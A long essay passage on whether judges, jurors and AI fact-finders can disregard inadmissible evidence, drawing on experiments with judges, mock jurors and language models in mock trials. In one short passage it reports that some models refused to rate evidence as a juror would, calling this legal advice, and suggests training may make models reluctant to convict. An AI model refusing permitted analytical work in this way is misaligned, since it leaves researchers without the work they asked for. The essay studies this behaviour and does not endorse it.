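The court in the rodeo case had nothing to connect A with the fence, but in Owen's case there is a message in which he admits the theft, and the judge keeps it from the jury. Jurors can easily disregard a message they have never seen. But a judge who sits without a jury usually has to read disputed evidence before excluding it, and jurors sometimes learn things they shouldn't from a careless witness or a newspaper. The law then requires both to decide as if they had never learned of it.

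### Two kinds of exclusion rule

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski use Mirjan Damaška's distinction between two kinds of exclusion rule. Intrinsic rules keep out relevant evidence because the fact-finder will probably be more accurate without it. For example, American federal judges may exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead a jury than to help it. Extrinsic rules protect something other than accuracy. They exclude conversations between clients and their lawyers, offers made in settlement talks, and confessions obtained after the police refused a suspect a lawyer.

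Some rules exclude evidence both because it may mislead and because excluding it serves another purpose. A settlement offer may be poor evidence of who is right, since people sometimes pay to end a dispute, and excluding it lets both sides negotiate freely. Rules against using an alleged rape victim's sexual history guard against stereotypes about consent and protect her privacy.

An intrinsic rule depends on a prediction about fact-finders that may be wrong. American courts generally don't let a jury treat a defendant's criminal record as evidence that he committed the new crime, whereas German prosecutors routinely read the record aloud. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) tested whether learning about a defendant's past makes people more likely to convict, using online experiments with 1,432 US participants. They all heard evidence about an employee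 accused of stealing $5,200 from a safe. Some also heard about his past, in one of five versions that ranged from suspicion of earlier thefts to a conviction for stealing a customer's bag on the same premises. None of the five significantly raised the conviction rate. Several older experiments found that a criminal record made mock jurors more likely to convict, so it remains unclear whether a record has this effect on people.

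Whether an AI fact-finder would give old convictions too much weight is a separate question. If tests showed that it did not, the intrinsic reason for hiding those convictions from it would disappear. The extrinsic rules would still apply, because they do not depend on any weakness in the fact-finder.

### Giving up accuracy for something else

Bentham thought that the privilege for conversations with lawyers mainly helps the guilty, because an innocent client has nothing damaging to confess. A similar objection applies to excluding Owen's message, which helps a thief at the garden centre's expense and does nothing for innocent people whose phones the police search without finding anything. The state could use the evidence and still discipline the officers or compensate the people they searched.

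The best defense of privilege is that much of the evidence it excludes exists only because of the rule. Suppose 100 clients each have a damaging secret, and with the privilege all of them tell their lawyers and the courts hear none of it. If 90 would keep quiet without the privilege, abolishing it would give the courts evidence in only 10 cases, and 90 clients would get advice from lawyers who don't know the facts. The same reasoning supports protecting settlement talks.

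It does not protect Owen's message, which he wrote without thinking about courts. The usual argument for excluding the message is deterrence, since police officers who cannot use what they find have less reason to search unlawfully. Supporters add that few people sue over an unlawful search, and that a police force is unlikely to punish an officer who caught a thief. The procedure-first case for excluding the message would hold even if the rule deterred nobody.

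The strength of the deterrence argument depends on how many unlawful searches the rule prevents, which is hard to measure. A court sees when a guilty person goes free because of the rule, but it does not see the searches that the rule prevented. A fact-finder who weighed these effects case by case would nearly always see a good reason to use the evidence, and so would an AI system built to be as accurate as possible in each case. This is a good reason for the law to settle the trade-off in advance, with a rule that binds the fact-finder.

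### Experiments on 265 judges

Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and his co-authors, who are law professors, gave questionnaires to 265 judges at five judicial training conferences. The judges came from federal courts, the courts of Maricopa County in Arizona, and another large urban court. Each invented case had a version with the forbidden evidence and a control version without it. In most of the cases, judges who saw the evidence ruled on whether to admit it before deciding the case.

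In one case, a freelance consultant called Jones claimed that a film studio's owner had promised him over breakfast that he would get a producer's credit. The owner was in a coma, and a waitress thought she had overheard the two men discussing it. Of the 45 judges in the control group, 25 (56%) found for Jones. Another 36 judges also read part of a taped conversation in which Jones told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of these, 24 ruled that the conversation was privileged, and only seven of the 24 (29%) then found for Jones.

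Any differences between the judges who excluded the tape and the others cannot explain the drop, because of all 36 judges who read it, including those who admitted it, 10 (28%) found for Jones. The tape itself changed the result, even for judges who had just ruled that they could not use it.

In another case, a masked man had robbed a shop at gunpoint. The police found a suspect through a partly remembered number plate, and the cashier thought his voice sounded right. Nine of the 51 control judges (18%) convicted him. The other 54 judges also learned that the police had refused his two requests for a lawyer, and that two hours later he wrote a confession. It mentioned that the robber had thrown away the mask and gun outside the shop, a detail the police had not told him. All but one of these judges excluded the confession, and 11 of those 53 (21%) convicted him, a difference from the control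 group that could easily be due to chance. Most of the 53 acquitted a man who was almost certainly guilty, as the law required.

The other five scenarios gave mixed results. The first of them had two versions, with a low and a high demand.

| What the judges had to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
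| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
| An injured man's old convictions for fraud | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a drug offender revealed after prosecutors promised not to use them | Average sentence of 78 months | 86 months |
| The drugs and gun that a car search produced | 24% thought the search justified | 28% |

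The search made no significant difference, and the evidence about the fraud convictions was weak. A few very large awards also exaggerate the effect of the settlement demands. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

Some judges may have used the forbidden evidence on purpose. A judge who learned the woman's sexual history might have concluded that the defendant was innocent and decided that acquitting him mattered more than the rule. But Wistrich and colleagues doubt that deliberate use explains the settlement results, since it is hard to see why a judge would choose to award a man less because he had once asked for less. They think the judges mostly tried to follow the rules but failed.

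Nobody knows why the judges managed to ignore the confession and what the search found. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful with decisions that an appeal court is likely to examine, and that those who read the confession may have demanded stronger proof from the remaining evidence to make up for what they knew. Judges may also lean towards the defendant when deciding guilt, since they used the sexual history, which helped one defendant, and ignored the confession, which hurt another. The drug offender's longer sentence does not fit that pattern, but the judges were not deciding his guilt.

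The cases were short and hypothetical, and the rulings had no real consequences. The groups were also small, so an effect of 30 percentage points would probably have shown up in the confession and search cases, but one of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiments are strong evidence that judges often fail to ignore information they are supposed to disregard, but much weaker evidence that they can reliably ignore confessions.

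### Jurors and the reason for the rule

There has been far more research on jurors. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors sometimes complied better when the judge gave a reason. Evidence that the judge admitted over a lawyer's objection had a significant effect on verdicts.

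Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers in which students read a weak murder case. Of the students who saw no further evidence, 24% convicted. When the judge admitted a recorded phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself, 79% did. When the judge told students to ignore the call because the police had recorded it without a warrant, 55% convicted. The call had raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points, and about 56% of that increase (31 points) remained after the instruction.

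Engel and colleagues also tested an unlawful wiretap in which the employee admitted taking the money. Their published odds correspond to conviction rates of about 56% without the wiretap, 94% with it, and 82% after a plain instruction to ignore it, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. About half remained when the researchers either warned participants that ignoring evidence is difficult and asked them to make an effort, or offered them 50 cents if their verdict matched the majority verdict of people who had never heard the wiretap.

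Kassin and Sommers also told a fourth group to ignore the call because the recording was too unclear. Only 24% of that group convicted, the same rate as among jurors who never heard of the call. Jurors in the study could ignore evidence when they had a reason to think it worthless, but not when they had to ignore good evidence for the sake of another principle. Instructions to ignore evidence may therefore work worst for extrinsic rules, which often exclude reliable evidence. The pattern is not universal, since at least one other study found that a legal explanation did not help.

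In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), Sklansky concludes that such instructions probably work, but imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others. He lists 33 experiments with conflicting results and rejects the common view that the instructions are useless. The figures above support him, since the instructions removed between a third and a half of the effect. But instructions sometimes backfire. In an early study, mock juries in a car accident case awarded an average of $33,000 when the defendant had no insurance and $37,000 when he had it. When the judge told them to ignore the insurance, they awarded $46,000.

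Better instructions may help. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, gave mock jurors grounds to suspect the evidence and a substantive reason to ignore it, asked them to commit to ignoring it, and had them write advice for future jurors. Together, these four measures lowered conviction rates. The goal is to match the rate among jurors who never heard the evidence, so a lower rate is not always better. In other studies, some jurors overcorrected and became too lenient.

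### Three ways to shield an AI fact-finder

A court that used an AI system to decide Owen's case could deal with his message in three ways:

- It could give the system the whole file and tell it to ignore the message.
- It could have a clerk remove the message before the system reads the file.
- It could have a separate system rule on whether the message is admissible, then pass on only the admitted evidence.

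The first option, an instruction to ignore the message, is the easiest and the riskiest. The message raises the probability of Owen's guilt from 80% to 97%, which multiplies the odds by about eight. Suppose the instruction removes half of the message's force, so that it multiplies the odds by about 2.8 (2.8 × 2.8 is about 8). The odds then rise from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1, or 92%. That is just above the 91% threshold, so the message's remaining force would be enough to convict Owen.

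No published experiment appears to have tested whether LLMs can ignore evidence that a court has excluded. The results for jurors may not carry over, because Harrington and Stillwell found in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* that models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini do not faithfully reproduce human jurors' reasoning. The nearest evidence concerns models that grade other systems' work. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Kapetanovic and colleagues showed such models earlier scores for the same work, and the models' own scores moved towards the earlier ones even when the models were told to disregard them. Other researchers found that models often do ignore a wrong reference answer, so the result depends on the task. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also reports evidence that simulated AI jurors form early impressions that are hard to shift, which is another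 reason not to show a model the message before the ruling.

Removing inadmissible evidence from the file avoids the problem, because the decision-maker then has nothing to ignore. A judge sitting alone cannot use this method in the same way. The judges had to read Jones's conversation with his lawyer to decide whether it was privileged, so they had already seen it when they decided the case. With AI, one copy of a model can read the conversation and rule on whether it is privileged, and a fresh copy with no access to the first one's work can decide the case from the admitted evidence.

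Courts can do something similar with people. In a jury trial, the judge already screens the evidence and the jurors decide the case. For trials without a jury, Wistrich and colleagues propose having one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence while another decides the case. The drawback is that two judges have to learn the same case. Running a second copy of a model adds little cost, so a court that used AI would have less excuse for combining the two jobs.

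Removal has to be thorough, though. Owen's message might also appear in a police report, a lawyer's argument or the ruling that excluded it. If the first copy writes a summary for the second, the summary may call Owen's story about the motorbike "implausible" because of the message, without mentioning it. A visible gap can also give something away, since a page marked "confession removed" tells the reader nearly as much as the confession. (Evidence that nobody ever collected is a different problem, which arises later in unemployment claims.)

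Removal also fails when evidence is admissible for only one purpose. When a defendant testifies, an American court may let jurors use his old conviction to judge whether he is truthful but not whether he committed the crime. If a clerk removes the conviction, the fact-finder loses evidence it is entitled to use, but if it stays, the court must again rely on an instruction to limit how it is used.

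The third design adds the risk that the screening system could wrongly exclude evidence that would clear the defendant, and the deciding system would have no way of noticing. Both sides therefore need to see every ruling and the item it concerns, and be able to ask a human judge to reverse it. That judge should not also review the final decision on the facts, because they will have seen the excluded evidence and may be influenced by it.

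### What the model already knows

Even if evidence is completely removed from the file of a famous case, an AI system may have learned about it in training. Suppose someone asks an AI system to decide Simpson's criminal trial on the evidence the 1995 jury heard. The file contains no photographs of him wearing the shoes, because they emerged later. But a model trained on public writing about the case has probably learned about the photographs, the civil verdict and many opinions about his guilt.

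Courts deal with the same problem in jurors by asking what they have read about the case and dismissing those who know too much. Questioning works less well on a model, because its replies may not reveal everything its training contributed to an answer. Changing the names helps only if the facts are ordinary. The O.J. Simpson case, for example, would be recognizable under any names because it involved a retired football star, two victims and a bloody print from a rare Italian shoe.

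A better safeguard is to use a model whose training ended before the alleged crime and which has no internet access. It would have no access to news of the crime, although its training data might cover a well-known defendant's past. This would work for most new prosecutions, but not for retrials of old cases if only recent models are good enough. For those retrials, a court could first test whether the model's training data covered the case, by changing the names and asking the model for facts that the file leaves out. If it guessed correctly about the shoes, the court would have a good reason not to use it, though a wrong guess would not prove that its training data left out the case. This problem is unlikely to arise for defendants like Owen, because cases as small as £900 missing from a garden centre get very little coverage.

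### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the three designs on a few hundred invented cases, which no model could have met in training. Each case would have a single disputed item, and each model would decide it several times under five conditions:

1. The file never contained the item.
2. The court admitted the item.
3. The file contains the item, with an instruction to ignore it because it is unreliable.
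4. The file contains the item, with an instruction to ignore it because the police obtained it unlawfully.
5. A separate system excluded the item and passed on the rest of the file.

The main measure would be the share of the item's effect that remains, as in the calculation for Kassin and Sommers. If a model convicts in 30% of cases under the first condition, 80% under the second and 40% under the fourth, then 10 points of the item's 50-point effect remain, or 20%. That would be much better than the students' 56%, but it would still change the verdict in one case in ten. Comparing the third and fourth conditions would show whether models, like those students, find it harder to ignore good evidence than bad. The fifth condition would show whether any information about the item gets through the screening.

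Half of the inadmissible items should help the defendant, because in one study on Sklansky's list, jurors ignored inadmissible evidence for the prosecution when told to, but not inadmissible evidence for the defence. Researchers should also compare the models' verdicts rather than rely on their written reasons, because an item could influence a model's verdict even if the model leaves it out of its explanation.

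A court could use the same method in a real case. American appeal courts let a verdict stand despite a mistake about evidence if they consider the mistake harmless, but they cannot ask the same jury to decide again without the evidence. If software had decided the case, they could run the case many times with Owen's message in the file and many times without it, and see how often the verdict changed.

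## A robbery case before three AI jurors

On 24 October 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina (UNC) argued an invented robbery case before a jury of three chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The chatbots acquitted the defendant. In the real juvenile case on which the exercise was based, a judge had convicted the defendant and the North Carolina Court of Appeals had upheld the conviction. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the mock trial, had been the defence lawyer in the real case.

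### The case against Henry Justus

The fullest account of the trial is UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The defendant, Henry Justus, is a 17-year-old Black student at a school where one student in ten is Black. Victor Fehler, a white 15-year-old, testified that another Black student demanded his money while Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare. Fehler said he would have had a chance to run if Justus had not been there. The prosecutor argued that Justus, who was much bigger than Fehler, had stepped away from the wall, boxed him in and smiled. Justus testified that he never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about a robbery. His lawyer suggested that Fehler was testifying honestly, but that fear and assumptions about three Black students standing together had misled him.

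Nobody claimed that Justus took the money or asked for it, so the case depended on whether he meant to help. Under North Carolina law, as the state's Court of Appeals repeated in 2014, being at the scene of a crime is not enough to convict someone, even if he silently approves of it. The defendant must aid or encourage the person committing the crime, or let that person know that he intends to help. A fact-finder may infer this intention from the defendant's actions and his relationship with that person.

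The students had no script. Software transcribed their words and passed the text to the models, along with the jury instructions, according to the law school's announcement, *Law School Students to Argue Before Jury of AI Programs* (2025). The models' answers reflect the central instruction that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Justus shared the robber's intent or assisted him.

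Cade reports in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* that the jurors deliberated for nearly 13 minutes, over several rounds. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. That was a weak reason, since Justus's own account put him at the scene. Claude favoured acquittal from the start, arguing that presence and an ambiguous reaction do not prove shared intent. Grok was initially "torn". After exchanging arguments, ChatGPT and Grok adopted Claude's position.

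Eli Lynn, a law student, complained in *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025) that the models kept returning to the difference between presence and participation. They seemed to ignore whether Justus knew the other students. This is a serious omission because the law allows a jury to infer intent from, among other things, a relationship with the robber.

Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that some models gave "undecided" as their answer, with confidence scores of about 0.55. Kotzen said that if 0.55 was a probability of guilt, the verdict should have been not guilty. A juror who is 55% sure of guilt is undecided about what happened but should have no difficulty acquitting, because 55% is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

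Kennedy concluded that AI should not serve on criminal juries, because people whose liberty is at stake want and need other people to judge them. This argument puts procedure first, and it would hold even if the models were more accurate than any jury. Kennedy was less sure about the future. Most American defendants plead guilty without a trial, so he thought the fair comparison might be between an AI trial and no trial. He also wondered whether people would accept AI verdicts after ten years of taking medical and personal advice from AI.

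### Why the acquittal does not show that the judge was wrong

Only the people in that school corridor could know what the real teenager intended, and Kennedy changed the facts for the mock trial. Justus is fictional, so there is no truth about whether he came off the wall. The judge watched the real witnesses, while the models read a transcript of law students playing them, so each verdict could be sensible given the evidence behind it.

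The appeal adds less evidence of guilt than it seems to. In *In re T.H.* (2012), another juvenile robbery case, the same appeal court viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the state and asked whether it was sufficient. A court that upholds a conviction on this basis has decided that a reasonable judge could convict, without deciding for itself whether the defendant did it.

Three jurors agreeing sounds like strong evidence, but its strength depends on how accurate they are and how independently they reason. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson worked on this problem in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements* (1837). Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of three jurors is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, a unanimous acquittal makes innocence

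0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93, or 93% likely.

If two of the jurors simply follow the third, their verdict is only 70% likely to be right. The UNC models read one another's arguments before they agreed, and developers train such models on much of the same text, so the lower figure may be more accurate. The 70% is also invented, and an acquittal by jurors of unknown accuracy is very weak evidence of innocence. Poisson showed that if a juror's chance of being right is as likely to be 30% as 70%, and likewise for every other pair of chances that add up to 100%, the verdict doesn't change the probability of guilt.

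The university also ran the trial only once. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a jury that acquits in 60% of runs would probably have reached the same verdict as one that always acquits.

### Two jury experiments repeated on language models

Controlled studies can avoid relying on a single run. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà et al., 2025) used AI models to repeat an experiment in which people had read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race, his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for 2,304 verdicts in total. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the results do not describe current systems.

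The models convicted in 21% of trials and the human participants in 49%, yet the models rated the defendant as slightly more likely to be guilty (64% on average, against 59%). Conviction rates also varied widely among the models. In the cases reported after five years, the odds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would convict were about one-fortieth of the odds for o1-preview. Claude put the probability of guilt at around 62% for nearly every defendant and almost always acquitted.

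The presence of five accusers multiplied the odds of conviction by 18. Five accusers who had not conferred would be real evidence of guilt, though the researchers treat the effect as a fallacy that models share with people. The exclusion rules determine whether a fact-finder may use that evidence. The effect of the defendant's job is harder to excuse. A dentist's odds of conviction were 1.25 times a landscaper's, but when o1-preview saw the two versions of the case side by side, it rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty.

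In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on a robbery in which a masked man fired into the floor of a shop. Two days later, police stopped the defendant in his car and found a 9-mm handgun. The case against him was a firearm examiner's comparison of that gun with the bullet from the shop. The researchers varied how the examiner worded the conclusion (seven versions), whether a defence lawyer cross-examined the examiner, and whether the model first received a 2016 report by US presidential science advisers that criticised such comparisons. They ran each of the 28 combinations 200 times, for a total of 5,600 verdicts.

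GPT-4o convicted in 9.4% of the trials, whereas people in the original experiment convicted in about half. Its low overall rate comes mostly from trials with a cross-examination or the report. Of the 525 convictions, only four came after a cross-examination and only one after the model had received the report. When it had neither, GPT-4o convicted in about 37% of trials, and the rate depended heavily on the examiner's wording.

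| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o, with no cross-examination or report | Human mock jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 21% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 0.5% | 39% |
| General features in "complete agreement" | 24% | 55% |
| A match, meaning "more likely than not" this gun | 38% | 60% |
| A match, with no qualification | 49% | 61% |
| A match to "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 73% | 55% |
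| A match in the Justice Department's wording | 76% | 62% |

(The human figures combine different conditions, but cross-examination made little difference to people.)

With the two strongest wordings, GPT-4o convicted more often than people did. The most damaging result is in the "more likely than not" row, where GPT-4o convicted in 38% of trials and people convicted even more often. In those trials, the examiner said only that the bullet more likely than not came from this gun. That matches only the civil standard of proof, and the prosecution had almost no other evidence.

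The right verdict on this record was probably an acquittal. The science advisers reported that examiners might declare a false match as often as once in 46 comparisons. Suppose 1,000 people in the area own a similar pistol and one of them is the robber. An examiner who tested every gun would match the robber's gun and mistakenly match about 22 others, so a match would mean this defendant had about a 4% chance of being the robber. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but even with 50 owners the chance would be only about 48%.

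### Evidence order and defendants' statements

If a fact-finder rates the same evidence differently when reading it in a different order, at least one of the ratings is wrong, even if nobody knows the truth. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage pointing to guilt and one to innocence. Each model rated guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials. In half of the conditions, the model also had to give a rating after the first passage. The researchers compared the results with ratings from Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

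| | Guilt rating, incriminating passage first | Guilt rating, incriminating passage last | Difference | Difference when an early rating was required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Whatever came last counted for more. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by about a third of a point but did not remove it. GPT-5.2, a later model that OpenAI has also since replaced, was much steadier than GPT-4o or the people. A court could reduce the remaining effect by running each file in both orders, which it cannot do with a human jury. But steadiness is only part of accuracy, since a program that rated every defendant at 5 would show no order effect.

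*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented and deliberately controversial cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Twenty newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played 12 jurors with political views from very conservative to very liberal. They decided each case with and without a statement from the defendant. A legal expert ranked the possible convictions by severity from 0 (acquittal) to 15.

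In 15 of the 20 models, the defendant's statement made the average result harsher, often because the simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission or distrusted emotion. The changes in the average were small, ranging from an increase of 0.59 points for Qwen3 to a reduction of 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.5, the result was harsher with the statement in 9.0% of comparisons and less severe in 8.8%. Some of those differences may just be variation between runs of the same prompt. The simulated juror's politics had a clearer effect, with conservative jurors consistently harsher than liberal ones. A court that told a model what kind of juror to simulate would therefore influence the verdict.

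### What a low conviction rate means

The models in the first two studies convicted less often than people. They may have demanded stronger proof, but an ordinary standard of proof would explain the acquittals in the assault study. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that judges asked to put a number on reasonable doubt usually choose between 75% and 95%. An average rating of 64% is below that range, so the human participants seem lenient about proof.

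Researchers could test whether the models apply the standard of proof by changing only that standard. Under the civil standard, a model that rates guilt at 64% should find against the defendant. Guilt ratings should stay the same, while findings against defendants should rise sharply. If the findings hardly changed, the models were not really using the standard. Researchers could also strengthen the evidence in small steps and record the guilt rating at which each model starts to convict. A court might not be allowed to set that threshold by giving the model a number. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), which *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses, Nevada's Supreme Court reversed a trial judge who had told jurors that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten.

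Alternatively, training may have made models reluctant to accuse anyone. Developers train them to avoid harmful statements about people, and a guilty verdict may resemble one. When Harrington and Stillwell asked models to rate evidence as a juror would, some similarly refused, saying this would be legal advice. In their later comparison with human mock jurors, Claude Sonnet 4 rated confessions 2.34 points less incriminating than the humans did on a ten-point scale, while Gemini 2.5 rated them 0.81 points more incriminating, so language models are evidently not all lenient. To test for reluctance, researchers could include cases with overwhelming evidence, in which a merely careful model should convict every time. They could also put the same evidence into a dispute with no accused person, such as which of two machines caused a fault. If the model became more confident when no person could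 be blamed, its earlier caution had little to do with the evidence.

The more flattering explanation is that models weigh evidence better than people do. GPT-4o's response to the cross-examination fits this, because the defence lawyer's criticisms were sound and people largely ignored them. But a model that gave way to any challenge would have produced the same four convictions in 2,800 trials. The study did not test a cross-examination that sounded just as confident but made only bad points, which should not sway a good fact-finder.

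Even with these tests, a conviction rate cannot measure accuracy. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and two systems each convict 210. One convicts 205 guilty people and five innocent ones, while the other convicts 105 of each. Both have a conviction rate of 21%, but the second is no more accurate than choosing 210 defendants at random.

### Finding cases with a known answer

To tell those two systems apart, researchers need cases where they know who did it without relying on a verdict. For example, they could stage thefts by asking some volunteers to take cash from an office and others to run a harmless errand there. They would then interview everyone and collect door records and witness statements, and a human or AI fact-finder would judge each volunteer from the file. The researchers would know for certain who took the cash, but the volunteers would be stealing on instructions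 and would not fear prison, so they might lie differently from real suspects. The mix of cases would also be artificial, because the researchers would choose how many suspects were guilty, whereas police and prosecutors drop many weak cases before trial.

Researchers could take real cases that ended in DNA exonerations, give a model the original trial file without the later DNA result, and see whether it would have convicted. Because every defendant in these cases was innocent, a model that always acquitted would score 100%, so researchers would have to add cases in which later DNA testing confirmed the conviction. The collection would still consist mainly of rapes and murders, because those are the crimes in which offenders most often leave biological traces. The better-known cases would also be in the models' training data. DNA does not always show whether the defendant was guilty, as Victor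 Nealon's case showed.

Researchers should score the probability and the verdict separately. A common way to score a probability is to square the difference between it and the truth, counting guilt as 1 and innocence as 0. An 80% probability of guilt gives a score of 0.04 if the person is guilty and 0.64 if the person is innocent. A lower average score is better. The verdict should be judged by whether it follows from the fact-finder's probability and the standard of proof. A fact-finder who thinks there is an 80% chance that Owen is guilty and acquits him has applied the law correctly.

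The number of different cases matters more than the number of verdicts. GPT-4o's 5,600 verdicts all concerned one shop robbery, so they provide much more evidence about how the model judges that robbery than about how it would judge another. Suppose one system wrongly convicts 2% of innocent defendants and another 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need over 1,100 innocent defendants for each system, or somewhat fewer if both judged the same cases. DNA has cleared only hundreds of people in the United States, so most of the cases would have to be staged.

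Staging could also cover disputes about whether someone intended to help, which DNA cannot settle. Nobody in the Justus case disputed who was in the corridor. Researchers could have a volunteer demand money from an actor while a second volunteer stood behind the actor. In half of the runs the second volunteer would have agreed to help, and in the other half they would know nothing about the plan. The actor would not know which, and would testify honestly about what the second volunteer did. If a fact-finder convicted the helpers no more often than the bystanders, then evidence like Fehler's cannot distinguish the two, at least for that fact-finder, and acquittal is the right verdict on such a record even when the person by the wall had agreed to help.

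## GPT-4o and GPT-5 tested against federal judges

The AI jurors had to work out what had happened. In other experiments, researchers state the facts and ask only how the law applies to them, which is closer to the work of an appeal judge. A correct answer can still be a bad decision. If the law gives tenants 14 days to challenge an eviction, with no exceptions, and a tenant files on day 15 because she was in hospital, a system that applies the rule correctly evicts her. The stated facts may also be false, as they were in Seema Misra's case, and a system that correctly applied the law of theft to them would still convict an innocent woman.

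False statements of the law cause similar problems. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) compared how legal and medical language models use outside sources. The medical models reliably did better with verified sources. The legal models had difficulty telling useful citations from misleading ones, and they tended to follow a false source that looked authoritative even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Larger models were more prone to this.

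### The war crimes appeal

A formalist judge decides by rules and precedents alone. Legal realists think that judges also respond to their sense of fairness and to the people in front of them. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) tested both descriptions on US federal judges. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The arguments concerned one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied an earlier decision on that point (the precedent) and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

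In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal and compared its rulings with those of 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and the defendant's character did not, which is what the professors had wrongly predicted for the judges. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it outright to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. They report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

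They concluded that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because otherwise they would have had to say that students judge better than professionals. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025) found this argument very funny. The argument is not strong, because it assumes that anything judges do and students don't must be wise. Experience may also teach judges to trust their impressions of people too much. A defendant's sympathetic character might be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it doesn't affect whether the lower court got a point of law right. The tenant's hospital stay is different, because it explains why she missed the deadline.

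The judges' treatment of the precedent is easier to defend. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, so a good judge might have felt free not to follow it, and GPT-4o may have given it too much weight. The experiment also had only 31 judges in four groups, or about eight per group. With so few judges, an effect would probably have gone undetected unless the precedent changed the ruling in at least roughly 45 of every 100 cases.

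### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute, taken from an experiment in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide an invented case about a car accident with connections to both Kansas and Nebraska. They had to decide which state's law applied, which determined whether the law capped the injured person's damages.

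Each judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming's fixed rule requires the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is usually the parties' home state if they share one. The correct answer therefore depended on where the judge sat.

| | Judge in Wyoming (rule) | Judge in South Dakota (standard) |
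|---|---|---|
| Accident in the state with the cap, both parties live in the other | Cap | No cap |
| Accident in the state without the cap, both parties live in the other | No cap | Cap |

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in every trial, compared with 52% for the judges. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, lists the other models' scores.

| Decision-maker | Legally correct |
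|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A score of 52% on a question with two possible answers can come from a consistent habit as well as from guessing. A judge who never applied the cap would be right in two of the four situations in the first table. So would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident, who would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges did award full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) reported that judges who were supposed to use the "most significant relationship" standard tended to decide by the place of the accident. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout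 may have reached 50% in a similar way.

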